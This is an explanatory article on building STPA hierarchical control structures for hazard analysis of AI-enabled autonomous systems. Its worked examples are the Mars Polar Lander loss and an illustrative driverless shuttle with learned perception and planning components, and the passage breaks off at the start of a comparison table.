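# Hierarchical Control Structure Models of AI-Enabled Autonomous Systems for Hazard Analysis

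## What a hierarchical control structure is and why hazard analysts build one

A hierarchical control structure is a model of a system as a set of feedback control loops. It shows which people, organisations and machines give commands, what they command, and what information comes back to them. Controllers with more authority are drawn higher. To find out how an aircraft, a car or a chemical plant could cause harm, engineers draw this model before they ask which commands could be dangerous and why anyone or anything would give them. The model is part of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for practitioners.

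Analysts now draw the same kind of model for AI-enabled autonomous systems. In these systems, software with machine-learned parts makes some of the decisions that a driver, pilot or operator would otherwise make.

### Accidents in which no part breaks

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst divides the system into components, lists the ways each one can fail, and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts with an unwanted event and traces it back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both methods suit accidents in which each event leads to the next, such as a tank rupture. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank ruptures at operating pressure. An engineer can interrupt this chain of events with stronger metal or a barrier.

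Analyzing a system part by part and adding up the results is accurate only if the parts work independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and affect one another in ways that an analyst can examine two at a time, without feedback loops. Leveson and Thomas accept that these conditions held well enough for the electromechanical systems of the past. Software violates them because it couples parts that used to be separate. Failure probabilities also suit software poorly, because they assume that failures happen at random, while a program with a wrong rule does the wrong thing every time the same conditions recur.

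Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost contact with during its descent to Mars on 3 December 1999. The fullest account is the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission. Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, because the software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs swung out at about 1,500 metres, and the software recorded it as a landing. When the software began using the sensor data at 40 metres, it would have shut off the engines immediately, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second instead of the intended 2.4.

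In this account, no part broke. The sensors behaved as sensors of that type normally do, and the engines shut down when commanded. The Handbook simplifies the case slightly. The lander sent no data during its descent, so premature shutdown is only the most probable cause. The Handbook also says that the software requirements omitted the false signals, but the JPL Special Review Board found that the requirements did call for the software to ignore such signals but did not describe them, and that the programmers did not properly account for them.

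After NASA lost the lander's sister craft in September 1999, JPL had more than 50 senior experts review the landing, and their fault tree included a premature trigger of the touchdown sensor. The contractor's description of the software then reassured them, according to the JPL Special Review Board. A fault tree can therefore include this kind of event, but the experts lacked a correct account of how the software would register a landing that had not happened, and the tree did not supply one.

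### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over a system's behaviour. In this model, a design has to control both broken parts and harmful interactions between parts that work. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) describes STAMP as the theory and STPA as a method built on it.

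Control here is broad enough to include interlocks, maintenance schedules, regulations and incentives. The most important form for the model is the feedback loop. A *controller* is a person, organisation or machine that makes decisions to achieve a goal. It gives *control actions*, or commands, to a *controlled process*, which is whatever it acts on. The controller uses *feedback*, the information that comes back, to update its *process model*, meaning its beliefs about the controlled process, the environment and other controllers. A *control algorithm* then uses those beliefs to select the next command. In a human controller, the process model is a mental model, and the control algorithm may be a written procedure or a habit.

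"Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply a mind. In the lander, the controller was the flight software and the controlled process was the engines and, through them, the descent. Feedback came from the leg sensors and a radar that measured altitude. The relevant belief was a single stored variable, which became true when a leg sensor read "on" twice in a row, ten milliseconds apart. The control algorithm stopped the engines if that variable was true, the sensor was healthy and the radar had reported 40 metres. The code never reset the variable to false after the signal ended. A check at 40 metres could detect a sensor that was stuck on at that moment, but by then the sensors no longer read "on" and the variable was still true. According to the JPL Special Review Board, engineers on the next lander project, due to fly in 2001, fixed the fault by adding one line of code.

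Feedback can mislead even when the signal arrives intact. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft signal named "flaps extended". The engineers had fully specified its format and timing, but not whether it indicated the position of the flaps or of the lever that commands them. After a hydraulic failure the two positions differ, and a function that receives the signal can misinterpret it.

A controller may also act before it receives feedback. For example, a driver who sees a hill presses the accelerator before the car begins to slow. To do this, the controller needs a process model that includes a prediction as well as the current state, and either can be wrong.

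### From single loops to a hierarchy

Most systems contain many loops, and one controller is often the controlled process of another. In commercial aviation, air traffic control directs the flight crew, the crew directs the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the physical controls. A hierarchical control structure stacks these loops in one drawing, with at least five kinds of element:

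- controllers
- controlled processes
- control actions
- feedback
- other inputs and outputs, which are neither control nor feedback

The vertical axis represents control and authority. Each entity has authority over those immediately below it and is subject to those immediately above. Downward arrows represent commands, and upward arrows represent feedback. The physical process sits at the bottom, and the highest levels can be far removed from the machinery. For an autonomous vehicle under test, Thomas includes safety drivers, test planners, trainers, an engineering team and programme management as well as the vehicle.

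Analysts can sometimes spot a flaw from the diagram alone. A controller may have to choose a command without the feedback it needs, or information may go to someone who can't act on it. Two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same equipment, with no way to resolve the conflict.

A hierarchical control structure is a functional model and does not show physical connections. A remote pilot's command to a drone may pass through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, yet an early control structure needs only one arrow for it. Two components may have no link in the model even if they sit so close together that a fire in one would reach the other. Analysts also cannot run the model as a simulation, if only because it includes people and institutions for which no executable model exists.

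A downward arrow from air traffic control to the flight crew means that the design provides a way to send instructions. The radio may still fail, the instruction may be wrong, or the pilots may disregard it to keep the flight safe. Similarly, an upward arrow means that the design provides a way to send feedback, which may not arrive or may be inaccurate. Later steps of the analysis examine these possibilities.

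### The four steps of STPA

1. The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis: what losses to prevent, where the system ends and its environment begins, and which states of the system are hazardous.
2. The analyst builds the control structure, starting with a few abstract boxes and adding detail.
3. For every control action in the structure, the analyst asks in what circumstances it could lead to a hazard.
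4. The analyst looks for the reasons why such a command might occur, and why a safe command might go astray.

A *loss* is harm that some stakeholder finds unacceptable, usually death or injury, but also a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, in worst-case conditions, leads to a loss. The distinction depends on what engineers can control. They cannot control the wind direction at a nuclear plant, but they can act on the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that engineers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though it can lead to a loss, because aircraft are meant to fly.

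Analysts derive a *safety constraint*, a condition the system must satisfy to prevent a hazard, by inverting the hazard. If the hazard is that an aircraft slows too little after landing, the constraint is that it must slow at a stated rate within a stated time. A *responsibility* is the part of a safety constraint assigned to one controller. Analysts can derive much of the control structure from these responsibilities.

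The third step identifies *unsafe control actions*, which lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the four types with an airliner's automatic brake controller, and the same types apply to the lander's shutdown command.

| Type | Automatic brake: "brake" | Mars Polar Lander: "stop the engines" |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No braking after landing, although the crew has armed the controller | No shutdown once the lander is on the ground |
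| The controller gives the command | Braking during a normal takeoff | Shutdown while the lander is still above the surface |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking begins too long after touchdown | Shutdown comes more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Does not apply, since shutdown is a single command with no duration |

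Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete. When a command specifies an amount, the second type includes commanding too much, too little or in the wrong direction, as when the brakes pull the aircraft to one side.

A full statement of an unsafe control action names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI systems, keeps all five parts. The context is essential because designers would not include a command that was unsafe in every context. The context must describe the actual state of the world. "The controller brakes during a normal takeoff" does this, but "the controller brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" includes an explanation, which belongs in the fourth step of STPA. Analysts keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and a backup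 brake may fail when it is needed.

These explanations are called *loss scenarios*, and there are two kinds. The first explains why an unsafe control action occurs. The controller may have failed physically, its control algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have sent it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. For example, an automatic brake may do nothing after landing because its process model wrongly indicates that the aircraft is still in the air. The analyst must then explain that error. One possible cause is that the wheels slid over a wet runway without turning, so the wheel-speed feedback never indicated a landing. The second kind of loss scenario begins with a sound command that the system carries out badly or not at all, for example because an actuator jams or a message arrives late.

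In the later steps, analysts examine each command shown by the arrows and look inside the boxes for causes. Leveson and Thomas are confident that analysts find more this way than with the older methods, but that is an empirical question.

The fourth step requires the analyst to look inside the boxes, which is harder when one of them is a *learned component*. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward, and not from written rules, such as an image classifier in a car or a neural network that steers a drone. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) accepts that ordinary STPA is sufficient where engineers understand a component's specification and implementation well, and examines whether machine learning calls for changes. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, give a reason to think it does for reinforcement learning, in which a program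 learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. STPA assumes that an analyst can pick out individual control actions and their contexts, but the logic behind a trained network's actions is spread across the whole network. The loop still describes the information that enters such a component and the commands that leave it, but the analyst also expects to find beliefs and decision rules inside that someone could write down. The lander's false belief was one named variable, and an engineer who read the code could see that nothing reset it. A trained network may have no variable that stands for "landed", and no place where an engineer could add a line to correct it.

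## Deriving the structure from hazards and responsibilities

Engineers can specify what a network must represent to do its job safely, even though they may be unable to determine what a trained network actually represents. They can do this before anyone has trained the network or chosen its sensors. The procedure in the *STPA Handbook* starts with a hazard, divides responsibility for preventing it among controllers, and uses each controller's responsibilities to derive the commands and information it needs.

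### From a hazard to feedback

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the procedure with the hazard of an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. To prevent this, someone or something has to control how the aircraft slows down, speeds up and steers. Each of these functions has narrower hazards with their own constraints. For slowing down, the hazards include too little deceleration after landing and deceleration during takeoff after the decision speed, when it is too late to stop on the runway. This refinement is optional, and small analyses don't need it.

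The analyst then picks subsystems that could enforce the constraints, such as wheel brakes and reverse thrust for slowing an aircraft. Each subsystem needs a controller. For the wheel brakes, this could be the flight crew alone or, as in Leveson and Thomas, the crew together with an automatic unit. Early in design, engineers can still choose the controller, using the hazards to help them decide. For a finished aircraft, the analyst records the existing choice.

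Next, the analyst divides the constraints into responsibilities. The crew decides when to brake and whether to do it manually or automatically. It also configures the automatic unit, monitors it and disables it if it malfunctions. The unit brakes when the crew asks, pulses the brakes in a skid, and brakes by itself after a landing or a rejected takeoff. The physical brakes are responsible for slowing the wheels on command. The control actions follow from these responsibilities. For example, a crew that has to configure and disable the unit needs commands to arm, set and disarm it.

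Feedback comes last. For each responsibility, the analyst works out what the controller must believe in order to carry it out, and then what information would keep that belief accurate. For the automatic brake unit, Leveson and Thomas arrive at the following:

| Responsibility | What the unit must believe | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when the crew asks | The crew has requested braking | Brake pedal applied |
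| Pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds, inertial reference unit |
| Brake automatically after a landing or rejected takeoff | The aircraft has landed, or the crew has rejected the takeoff | Weight on wheels, throttle lever angle |

If the analyst derives each controller's necessary beliefs from the hazards and responsibilities before listing sensors, a missing sensor shows up as a belief with no source of feedback. An analyst who started from the sensors already on the aircraft might never notice that one was missing.

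A row with every cell filled can still be inadequate. To disable a malfunctioning brake unit, the crew must believe it is malfunctioning, and Leveson and Thomas suggest that the unit could report its faults. But a unit that perfectly carries out a wrong rule, as the Mars Polar Lander's software did, has no fault to report. The crew would also need evidence from another source, such as the aircraft's actual deceleration.

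The analyst can begin the third step of STPA before the structure is complete. One controller, one control action and one controlled process are enough, and later steps can expose what is missing. Where a machine takes over an existing job, the analyst can also start building the structure from the work of the crew that does the job now.

### A driverless shuttle

Consider a small driverless bus that carries passengers through a town at up to 20 km/h. The shuttle is invented, and all its values are illustrative. Five parts of the system matter here:

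- A *learned object detector* turns camera images into a list of people, vehicles and other objects, with their positions.
- A *learned trajectory planner* uses the list to choose the shuttle's path and speed for the next few seconds.
- A *rule-based emergency-braking supervisor*, written as ordinary code, brakes fully when something is in the path and the shuttle is about to run out of room to stop.
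- A *remote operator* in a control room watches video from the shuttle and can tell it to stop, wait, go on or take another route, but has no steering wheel or pedals.
- A *fleet operator*, the company that runs the service, decides where, when and how fast shuttles may travel.

The hazard is that the moving shuttle comes within a fixed minimum distance of a person outside it. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Layers of System Safety* (Hegde, Yako and colleagues, 2019) uses similar wording for a driverless ride-sharing service, whose vehicle "does not maintain separation distance to objects". A looser wording can lead to an unworkable constraint. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, analyses a driverless machine that carries goods around an industrial site. One of the hazards it lists is that the machine moves when people are nearby. Read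 literally, the constraint that follows from this hazard would stop the machine from working on a site it shares with pedestrians. Berger notes that an analyst can refine the constraint by defining a radius around people.

Inverting the shuttle's hazard gives the first constraint, that the shuttle must keep at least the minimum distance from people outside it while it moves. The second constraint applies when the first is violated, and requires the shuttle to detect anyone inside the minimum distance and stop. A full analysis would include other hazards, such as a passenger who cannot get out.

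| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | What it must believe | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory planner | Choose a path and speed that keep the minimum distance from people | Follow trajectory | Where people are and where they are going; the shuttle's position and speed | Object list from the detector; position; wheel speed |
| Emergency-braking supervisor | Brake fully when the shuttle would otherwise soon be unable to stop short of something in its path | Emergency brake | Distance to the nearest object in the path; speed; how hard the shuttle can brake | Separate distance sensor; wheel speed; nothing yet for braking ability |
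| Remote operator | Decide whether and how a stopped shuttle may go on | Go on past obstacle; wait; take another route | Why the shuttle stopped; whether anyone is close to it | Video; the planner's reason for stopping |
| Remote operator | Stop a shuttle that behaves abnormally | Stop at next safe place | Whether the shuttle is behaving normally | Video; position; speed; alerts |
| Fleet operator | Decide where, when and how fast shuttles may run | Assign route; set speed limit; withdraw from service | Visibility, weather, roadworks and radio coverage on each route; the condition of each shuttle | Route surveys; weather data; incident and maintenance reports |

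The brakes, steering and motor are jointly responsible for carrying out these commands and for slowing the shuttle at 3 m/s² or more on a braking command.

In the table, the supervisor needs an estimate of how hard the shuttle can brake, but none of its feedback indicates whether the road is slippery. Engineers could add a sensor, pass on weather data from the fleet operator, or have the supervisor always assume a wet road and brake earlier. The supervisor has its own distance sensor because, if it used the learned detector's list, the planner and the supervisor would both miss anyone the detector missed.

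The fleet operator is at the top of the structure. It directs the remote operator through procedures and staffing, and sends routes and speed limits directly to the planner. The remote operator is one level down and commands the planner. The planner and the supervisor are side by side below the remote operator, and both command the vehicle at the bottom. The brakes follow the stronger of their braking commands, so the planner cannot cancel an emergency stop. A sideways arrow shows that the supervisor notifies the planner when it has intervened. Feedback runs up from the vehicle and its sensors to the planner and the supervisor, from the planner to the remote operator, and from all of these to the fleet operator. The detector is on the feedback path to the planner, although analysts also place such components elsewhere.

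*Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) assumes a similar division of labour for a fleet of driverless taxis. Only the vehicles control throttle, brakes and steering. Remote staff can override a vehicle's decisions, but only with commands such as an order to drive to a safe stopping place. The fleet operator enforces the area and speed limits that the developer of the driving system has set, and may add stricter ones.

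A different scheme divides the work by type of decision. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, model a car that drives itself on motorways while a human stands by to take over. Their strategic controller sets the goal of the trip, their tactical controller produces a trajectory, and their operational controller follows it. They keep the strategic decision inside the driving system so that the system can reject any destination it cannot confirm it can reach safely, whatever the user wants. The shuttle has no onboard controller responsible for refusing a route with a dangerous stop if the fleet operator assigns one. An analyst who compares the two schemes would probably give that responsibility to the planner or to a new controller.

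### Can the controller act in time?

A controller may have the right command and the right feedback and still be too slow. If a vehicle travels at speed *v*, its brakes take effect after a delay *t*, and it then slows at a steady rate *a*, the distance it needs to stop is

*d = vt + v²/(2a)*

The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the distance covered while braking. The delay runs from the moment a person steps into the road until the brakes take effect. Half a second is a plausible allowance for the supervisor to measure the distance, apply a rule and signal the brakes. With the remote operator, the video has to reach the control room, the operator has to notice the person and decide what to do, and the command has to travel back, for an illustrative total of three seconds.

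| Case (illustrative values) | Speed | Deceleration | Delay | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 20 km/h | 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 2.8 m | 5.1 m | 7.9 m |
| Remote operator | 20 km/h | 3 m/s² | 3 s | 16.7 m | 5.1 m | 21.8 m |
| Supervisor, slippery road | 20 km/h | 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 2.8 m | 10.3 m | 13.1 m |
| Supervisor, lower speed limit | 15 km/h | 3 m/s² | 0.5 s | 2.1 m | 2.9 m | 5.0 m |

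Suppose someone steps out 12 metres ahead of the shuttle. The supervisor can stop it with about four metres to spare. If the shuttle depended on the remote operator, it would reach the person at full speed, before the brakes took effect. The remote operator therefore cannot be responsible for emergency braking at this speed. With a three-second delay, the shuttle could stop within 7.9 metres only if it were travelling at about 8 km/h or less.

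A faster operator would reduce the difference, but the command would still depend on a radio link. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) consider it almost impossible to guarantee that such a link is reliable enough. They distinguish remote driving, in which a person brakes and steers in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person only gives the automated vehicle information or advice, as the shuttle's remote operator does. They conclude that the vehicle needs its own automatic fallback in both cases.

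Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the vehicle, and the driving system is outside its *operating domain*, the conditions for which engineers designed it. The researchers would allow remote operation only where a dedicated on-board system can still bring the vehicle to a stop at minimal risk. Hard braking may not be enough, since several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, and found this fallback unsafe under their assumptions.

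For the shuttle, this adds two responsibilities to the table. An onboard controller must bring the shuttle to a suitable stop if the link fails while the shuttle depends on the remote operator's advice. The fleet operator must make sure that nobody directs a shuttle into a place where it could not make such a stop. Emergency braking must also stay active while a person is directing the vehicle, just as Berger's machine keeps its safety functions on under remote control.

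The supervisor also has limits. If a person steps out five metres ahead at 20 km/h, the shuttle cannot stop in time even with no delay, because braking alone takes 5.1 metres. Only a controller that acts earlier can prevent this collision. The planner can slow down where parked cars block the view, or the fleet operator can set a limit of 15 km/h on that street, which reduces the stopping distance to five metres. Even then the shuttle would stop right beside the person, so it would have to go slower to keep the minimum distance.

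By the same arithmetic, the supervisor's distance sensor must reach the minimum distance plus at least 7.9 metres, or 13.1 metres if the road may be slippery. Berger assumes that her machine, which weighs up to about 30 tonnes loaded, needs at least 15 metres to stop from top speed on dry asphalt, and that its safety sensors detect a person at four metres at most. The machine also has lidar and radar, for which she gives no range, and she assumes that it can stop within the distance it observes. That assumption fails if the machine relies on the safety sensors alone at top speed. Berger deliberately keeps her worked analysis narrow and leaves out the machine's safety functions, so the mismatch does not come up.

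Leveson and Thomas recommend checking that each controller has the commands and feedback that its responsibilities require, but their checklist for the control structure does not include reaction time. Calculating whether a controller can react in time takes a few minutes and is worth doing when responsibilities are assigned. The third step of STPA should eventually catch a controller that is too slow, but by then the team may have based much of the analysis on an assignment that could never work. Ma and colleagues likewise recommend that designers allow for human and physical time limits, so that remote staff have long enough to do what the system requires of them.

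### How much detail to draw

In a first drawing, Leveson and Thomas would show two or three pilots as one "flight crew" and use a single "climb" command for every lever and switch that makes an aircraft climb. The analyst adds detail only where the analysis needs it. Berger similarly says that a team studying one controller on an autonomous ship can expand that controller's box to show its parts and leave the other boxes as they are.

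A useful rule for the shuttle is to split a box when its parts have different responsibilities or could represent the situation differently. A single box named "automated driving system" would hide the case in which the planner classifies the road as clear and the supervisor detects an obstacle, so the two need separate boxes. The brakes, steering, motor and trajectory-tracking software can share a box because they only carry out commands. Yang and colleagues similarly limit their operational controller to following the trajectory closely, and make the controller above it responsible for the trajectory's safety. They argue that this narrow task limits the number of loss scenarios and makes verification feasible. However, the lowest level would also carry out an unsafe trajectory, so the shuttle has a supervisor that can brake regardless of the trajectory.

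Physical packaging is a poor guide to grouping components, because the planner and the detector may run on the same computer but have different functions. Hegde and colleagues try two alternative groupings for their ride-sharing service and list the difference between structural grouping and abstraction as a problem for future work.

Leveson and Thomas leave individual sensors and actuators out of the first drawing and add them in the fourth step. Berger considers it impractical to redraw the structure so late. She prefers to examine sensors and actuators without redrawing it, or to include them from the start where they matter. Either approach can work if someone examines these components. Leaving out a command is riskier. An analyst can refine an abstract command later, but nobody will ask how a missing command could be unsafe, and Berger warns that such omissions carry through to the loss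 scenarios.

Labels on the arrows should name the information, such as "wheel speed", and not the medium that carries it, such as "shared bus". Boxes should likewise be named for their role, such as "autobrake controller", and not their hardware, such as "single-board computer". Leveson and Thomas also warn against vague labels such as "command" and "status". Hegde and colleagues label one arrow from the ride-sharing service's control centre to the vehicle "Trip Assignment". That label, unlike "command", prompts them to ask what happens if the assignment contains the wrong pick-up point or a hazardous one.

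Short labels still need notes to define their scope. If the shuttle's remote operator sends "go on", the planner could treat it as permission to pass one parked van or to ignore every obstacle until further notice. The label is therefore "go on past obstacle", and the notes should record which obstacle the permission covers and when it expires.

### Who controls whom

Analysts new to the method sometimes struggle to decide which way an arrow should point. Influence alone does not settle the direction, because a high-temperature signal can make a controller switch on a fan and still be feedback. Leveson and Thomas look for *purpose*, *supervision* and *authority*. A controller gives commands to achieve a goal, while a source of feedback can work without any knowledge of that goal. A controller also typically monitors what is below it, can judge its behaviour better, and steps in when necessary.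 Authority matters because one party can oblige another to act without controlling it. For example, a pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond, but has no authority to give it orders.

On the shuttle, the planner's request for help is like the pilot's emergency declaration. The remote operator has to respond, but the planner has no authority over the operator, so the request is feedback and its arrow points up. The detector's object list is also feedback, even though it affects almost everything the planner does, because the detector neither directs the planner nor monitors its driving. The remote operator does control the planner, even though the designers want the planner to reject a command to proceed if a child is standing in front of the shuttle.

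The emergency-braking supervisor belongs beside the planner, although its name suggests a place above it. The supervisor has a purpose and authority over the brakes, but it monitors the distance ahead rather than the planner's decisions, and it cannot tell the planner to choose another path. Its brake commands take priority over the planner's. If engineers later allowed the supervisor to reject trajectories before the vehicle carried them out, it would belong above the planner.

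People in the street are a borderline case. Yang and colleagues include the driving environment in the controlled process because, they argue, a vehicle can change its surroundings, for example by sounding its horn or using its lights. Other analysts treat the environment as an input to the controllers. By Leveson and Thomas's criteria, the shuttle has no authority over a pedestrian, who may ignore the horn. Either model is workable if it includes the horn as a control action that the planner can issue too late or not at all.

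Mistakes about direction usually do little damage, according to Leveson and Thomas. An analyst who draws a command as feedback will not examine it in the third step, but will still consider in the fourth what happens when that information is late or missing. Berger's analysis supports this. Her structure includes an arrow named "Environmental Data" from the site's traffic control system to the driverless machine, which she treats as a control action, although it looks more like information than a command. Among the dangers she finds are that the data arrive too late or not at all in extreme conditions. An analyst who had drawn the arrow as information could find the same dangers in the fourth step, by asking why the machine was driving too fast for the road. But teams can correct for the mistake this way only if they complete the fourth step. Yang and colleagues' paper covers only the second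 and third steps, so a command drawn as feedback would have gone unexamined there.

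## Where a learned component belongs in the structure

The analyst chose to draw the shuttle's object detector on the feedback path to the planner. A learned component in a control loop can be modeled as a sensor, the part of a controller that updates the process model, the control algorithm, or the whole controller. The choice affects which questions the analyst asks about the component during STPA, and therefore which requirements the analysis produces, but it does not change how the shuttle drives.

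### As a sensor

An analyst can draw a learned component as a sensor when engineers have defined its output in advance, such as a list of objects, and something else decides how to use it. Yang and colleagues treat perception this way. In their motorway car, a fusion system combines data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a single object model that the controllers use.

The third step of STPA then does not cover the detector, because a sensor gives no commands. The analyst considers the detector only in the fourth step, when looking for the source of a controller's false belief. Leveson and Thomas write that a sensor may mislead a controller because it has failed or lost power, because it is inaccurate, slow, worn or wrongly configured, or because it is operating in conditions that nobody anticipated.

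Most of these reasons apply to physical devices. A detector that overlooks a person in a dark coat has not failed, worn out or lost power. "Unanticipated conditions" covers the case, but the list doesn't suggest what those conditions might be. Older hazard analysis methods use guidewords, which are short prompts such as "late" or "more". *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) addresses the gap by adapting these guidewords to environmental effects and to the ways machine learning goes wrong. For the shuttle, useful prompts would include the detector classifying a person as a different object, putting them in the wrong place, or losing them from one image to the next.

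Showing a detector as a sensor in the control structure can also hide a decision. Detectors usually give each possible object a confidence score and report only objects that score above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer stops for objects that aren't there but more missed people. An analyst who treats the detector as a measuring device has no prompt to ask who chose that balance or why.

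### As the part that updates the process model

The analyst can instead draw the detector inside the planner's box. The camera image is then the feedback, and the detector turns it into the planner's model of the street. This works well for components whose output no sensor could measure, such as one that predicts where a pedestrian will walk next.

*A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) uses a three-level structure, with one automated-driving controller between the human driver and the vehicle. The controller's components come from SAE J3016, an industry standard that counts recognising objects as part of the driving task. Yang and colleagues use the same standard to separate their controllers but leave perception outside them, so the standard does not determine whether perception belongs inside a controller.

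If the detector is modeled as part of the controller, the analyst asks whether the controller misinterpreted correct information. Leveson and Thomas treat such misinterpretation as a separate cause from incorrect feedback. In one of their examples, an aircraft's brake unit pulses the brakes to stop a skid, and the measured wheel speed briefly falls to zero. The signal is correct, but the unit wrongly registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake.

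A camera image that clearly shows a pedestrian is also correct feedback. The analyst now has reason to ask what the planner should believe about places the camera cannot see, how long it should remember a person who has walked behind a van, and what it should assume about a shape it cannot identify. An analyst who had drawn the detector as a sensor might have stopped at "the detector missed her". However, the object list is now inside a box, which makes it easier to forget that engineers could inspect it. Filling in the process model also assumes that a learned component holds something like beliefs, which is a separate problem.

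### As the control algorithm

The shuttle's planner is a learned control algorithm that receives beliefs computed by other components and selects a trajectory. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* contains a similar case. It starts with an ordinary emergency-braking loop of sensors, controller and actuators, then makes the controller a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent observes the current state, estimates the future reward for each available action, and uses those estimates to choose an action.

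The third step applies in full here, because the learned component gives commands. The fourth step needs more adjustment. For an ordinary control algorithm, Leveson and Thomas ask whether the specified rule is wrong, whether the program departs from it, and whether changes over time have made it inadequate. Nobody wrote a braking rule for the agent, so the analyst can't check its program against one. The analyst can instead ask whether the reward that engineers wrote favours the behaviour they want, and whether training produced that behaviour. The question about change over time still applies, because streets and traffic can come to differ from those in training.

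### As the whole controller

An *end-to-end controller* maps sensor data directly to commands or trajectories. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A *monolithic* controller uses a single model to turn sensor input into actuator output. A *modular* one keeps separate parts for functions such as perception and planning, with explicit interfaces between them, but engineers train the parts together, so training adjusts both perception and planning in response to driving errors. In older modular systems, engineers developed each part separately and specified what passed between them.

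The simplest drawing of either kind is one box with sensor data going in and commands coming out. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) treats the whole automated driving platform as one such box, a controller that sends a "trajectory" to a motion controller. One unsafe control action it lists is that the platform provides no valid trajectory while the vehicle is driving too fast on a highway. The statement would apply equally well if the platform were a single neural network.

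They then determined the platform's process model by analyzing driving situations. An analyst can do the same for a monolithic network, and the result specifies what the network should represent. But in the fourth step, the analyst wants to know which belief was wrong and finds no component responsible for it.

Kou and colleagues object that the single box hides interactions between internal modules and does not lead analysts to ask about biased data or badly chosen training objectives. Their structure for a motorway driving system divides it into perception, navigation, and a combined module for prediction and planning. They claim that ordinary STPA would have missed most of the unsafe control actions they found. Many of these concern data and training, so a team that drew only the finished car would probably miss them, but the claim rests on their own results rather than a second team's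 analysis of the same car. They also limit the study to modular end-to-end systems; a monolithic network has no perception module for an analyst to draw.

### What goes when the object list goes

If the shuttle's developers replace the detector and the planner with a single network, they remove the object list, which several parts of the earlier analysis depended on.

With a separate detector, the engineers could make one component responsible for reporting people near the path. They could score its list of objects against images in which humans had marked every pedestrian, and a monitor on the shuttle could compare the list with readings from the separate distance sensor. The remote operator's feedback included the planner's reason for stopping, such as a parked van, which the planner could take from the list. After an incident, investigators could check whether the list had included the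 pedestrian, then examine the planner if it had and the detector if it had not. If a single network replaces the detector and planner, the engineers need to reassign all of these responsibilities, messages and checks, or the design will lose them.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, argues that the interface between perception, prediction and planning was itself a problem, calling it "ill-defined" in a post quoted in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports examples he gave, including whether to avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane and whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay put.

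This argument is reasonable in STPA's own terms. An object list that contains only "dog, 12 metres, stationary" omits the posture that would suggest the dog is about to run. The planner then lacks feedback it needs because of how engineers designed the interface. They can add a field for posture, but only after someone has realised that it matters. An end-to-end network can learn to use such cues without anyone naming them. Removing the interface avoids the errors it introduced, but developers lose a point where they could check the system.

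Elluswamy also describes tools that Tesla built to make its network interpretable, including one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions. Such tools can help engineers investigate a miss, but they would add feedback to the operating car's control structure only if a controller in that structure used their output.

Large shared models also have a commercial rationale. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the driving-software company Wayve, says his company wants to spread its costs over "one large intelligence" and adapt it to each customer instead of building a separate network for each application. Analysts will therefore have to deal with end-to-end controllers, even if pipelines are easier to draw.

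### One missed pedestrian in four placements

The shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h in the evening when a person in a dark coat steps out from between two parked vans 20 metres ahead. The camera image shows her, but the detector leaves her off the object list, and the planner maintains the shuttle's speed.

In the third step, the analyst identifies essentially the same unsafe control action wherever they place the learned component in the structure. The planner, or the network that has replaced it, provides a trajectory that continues at 20 km/h when a person is in the path. The placement determines how the analyst explains this unsafe action.

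| Learned component drawn as | Where the miss appears | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
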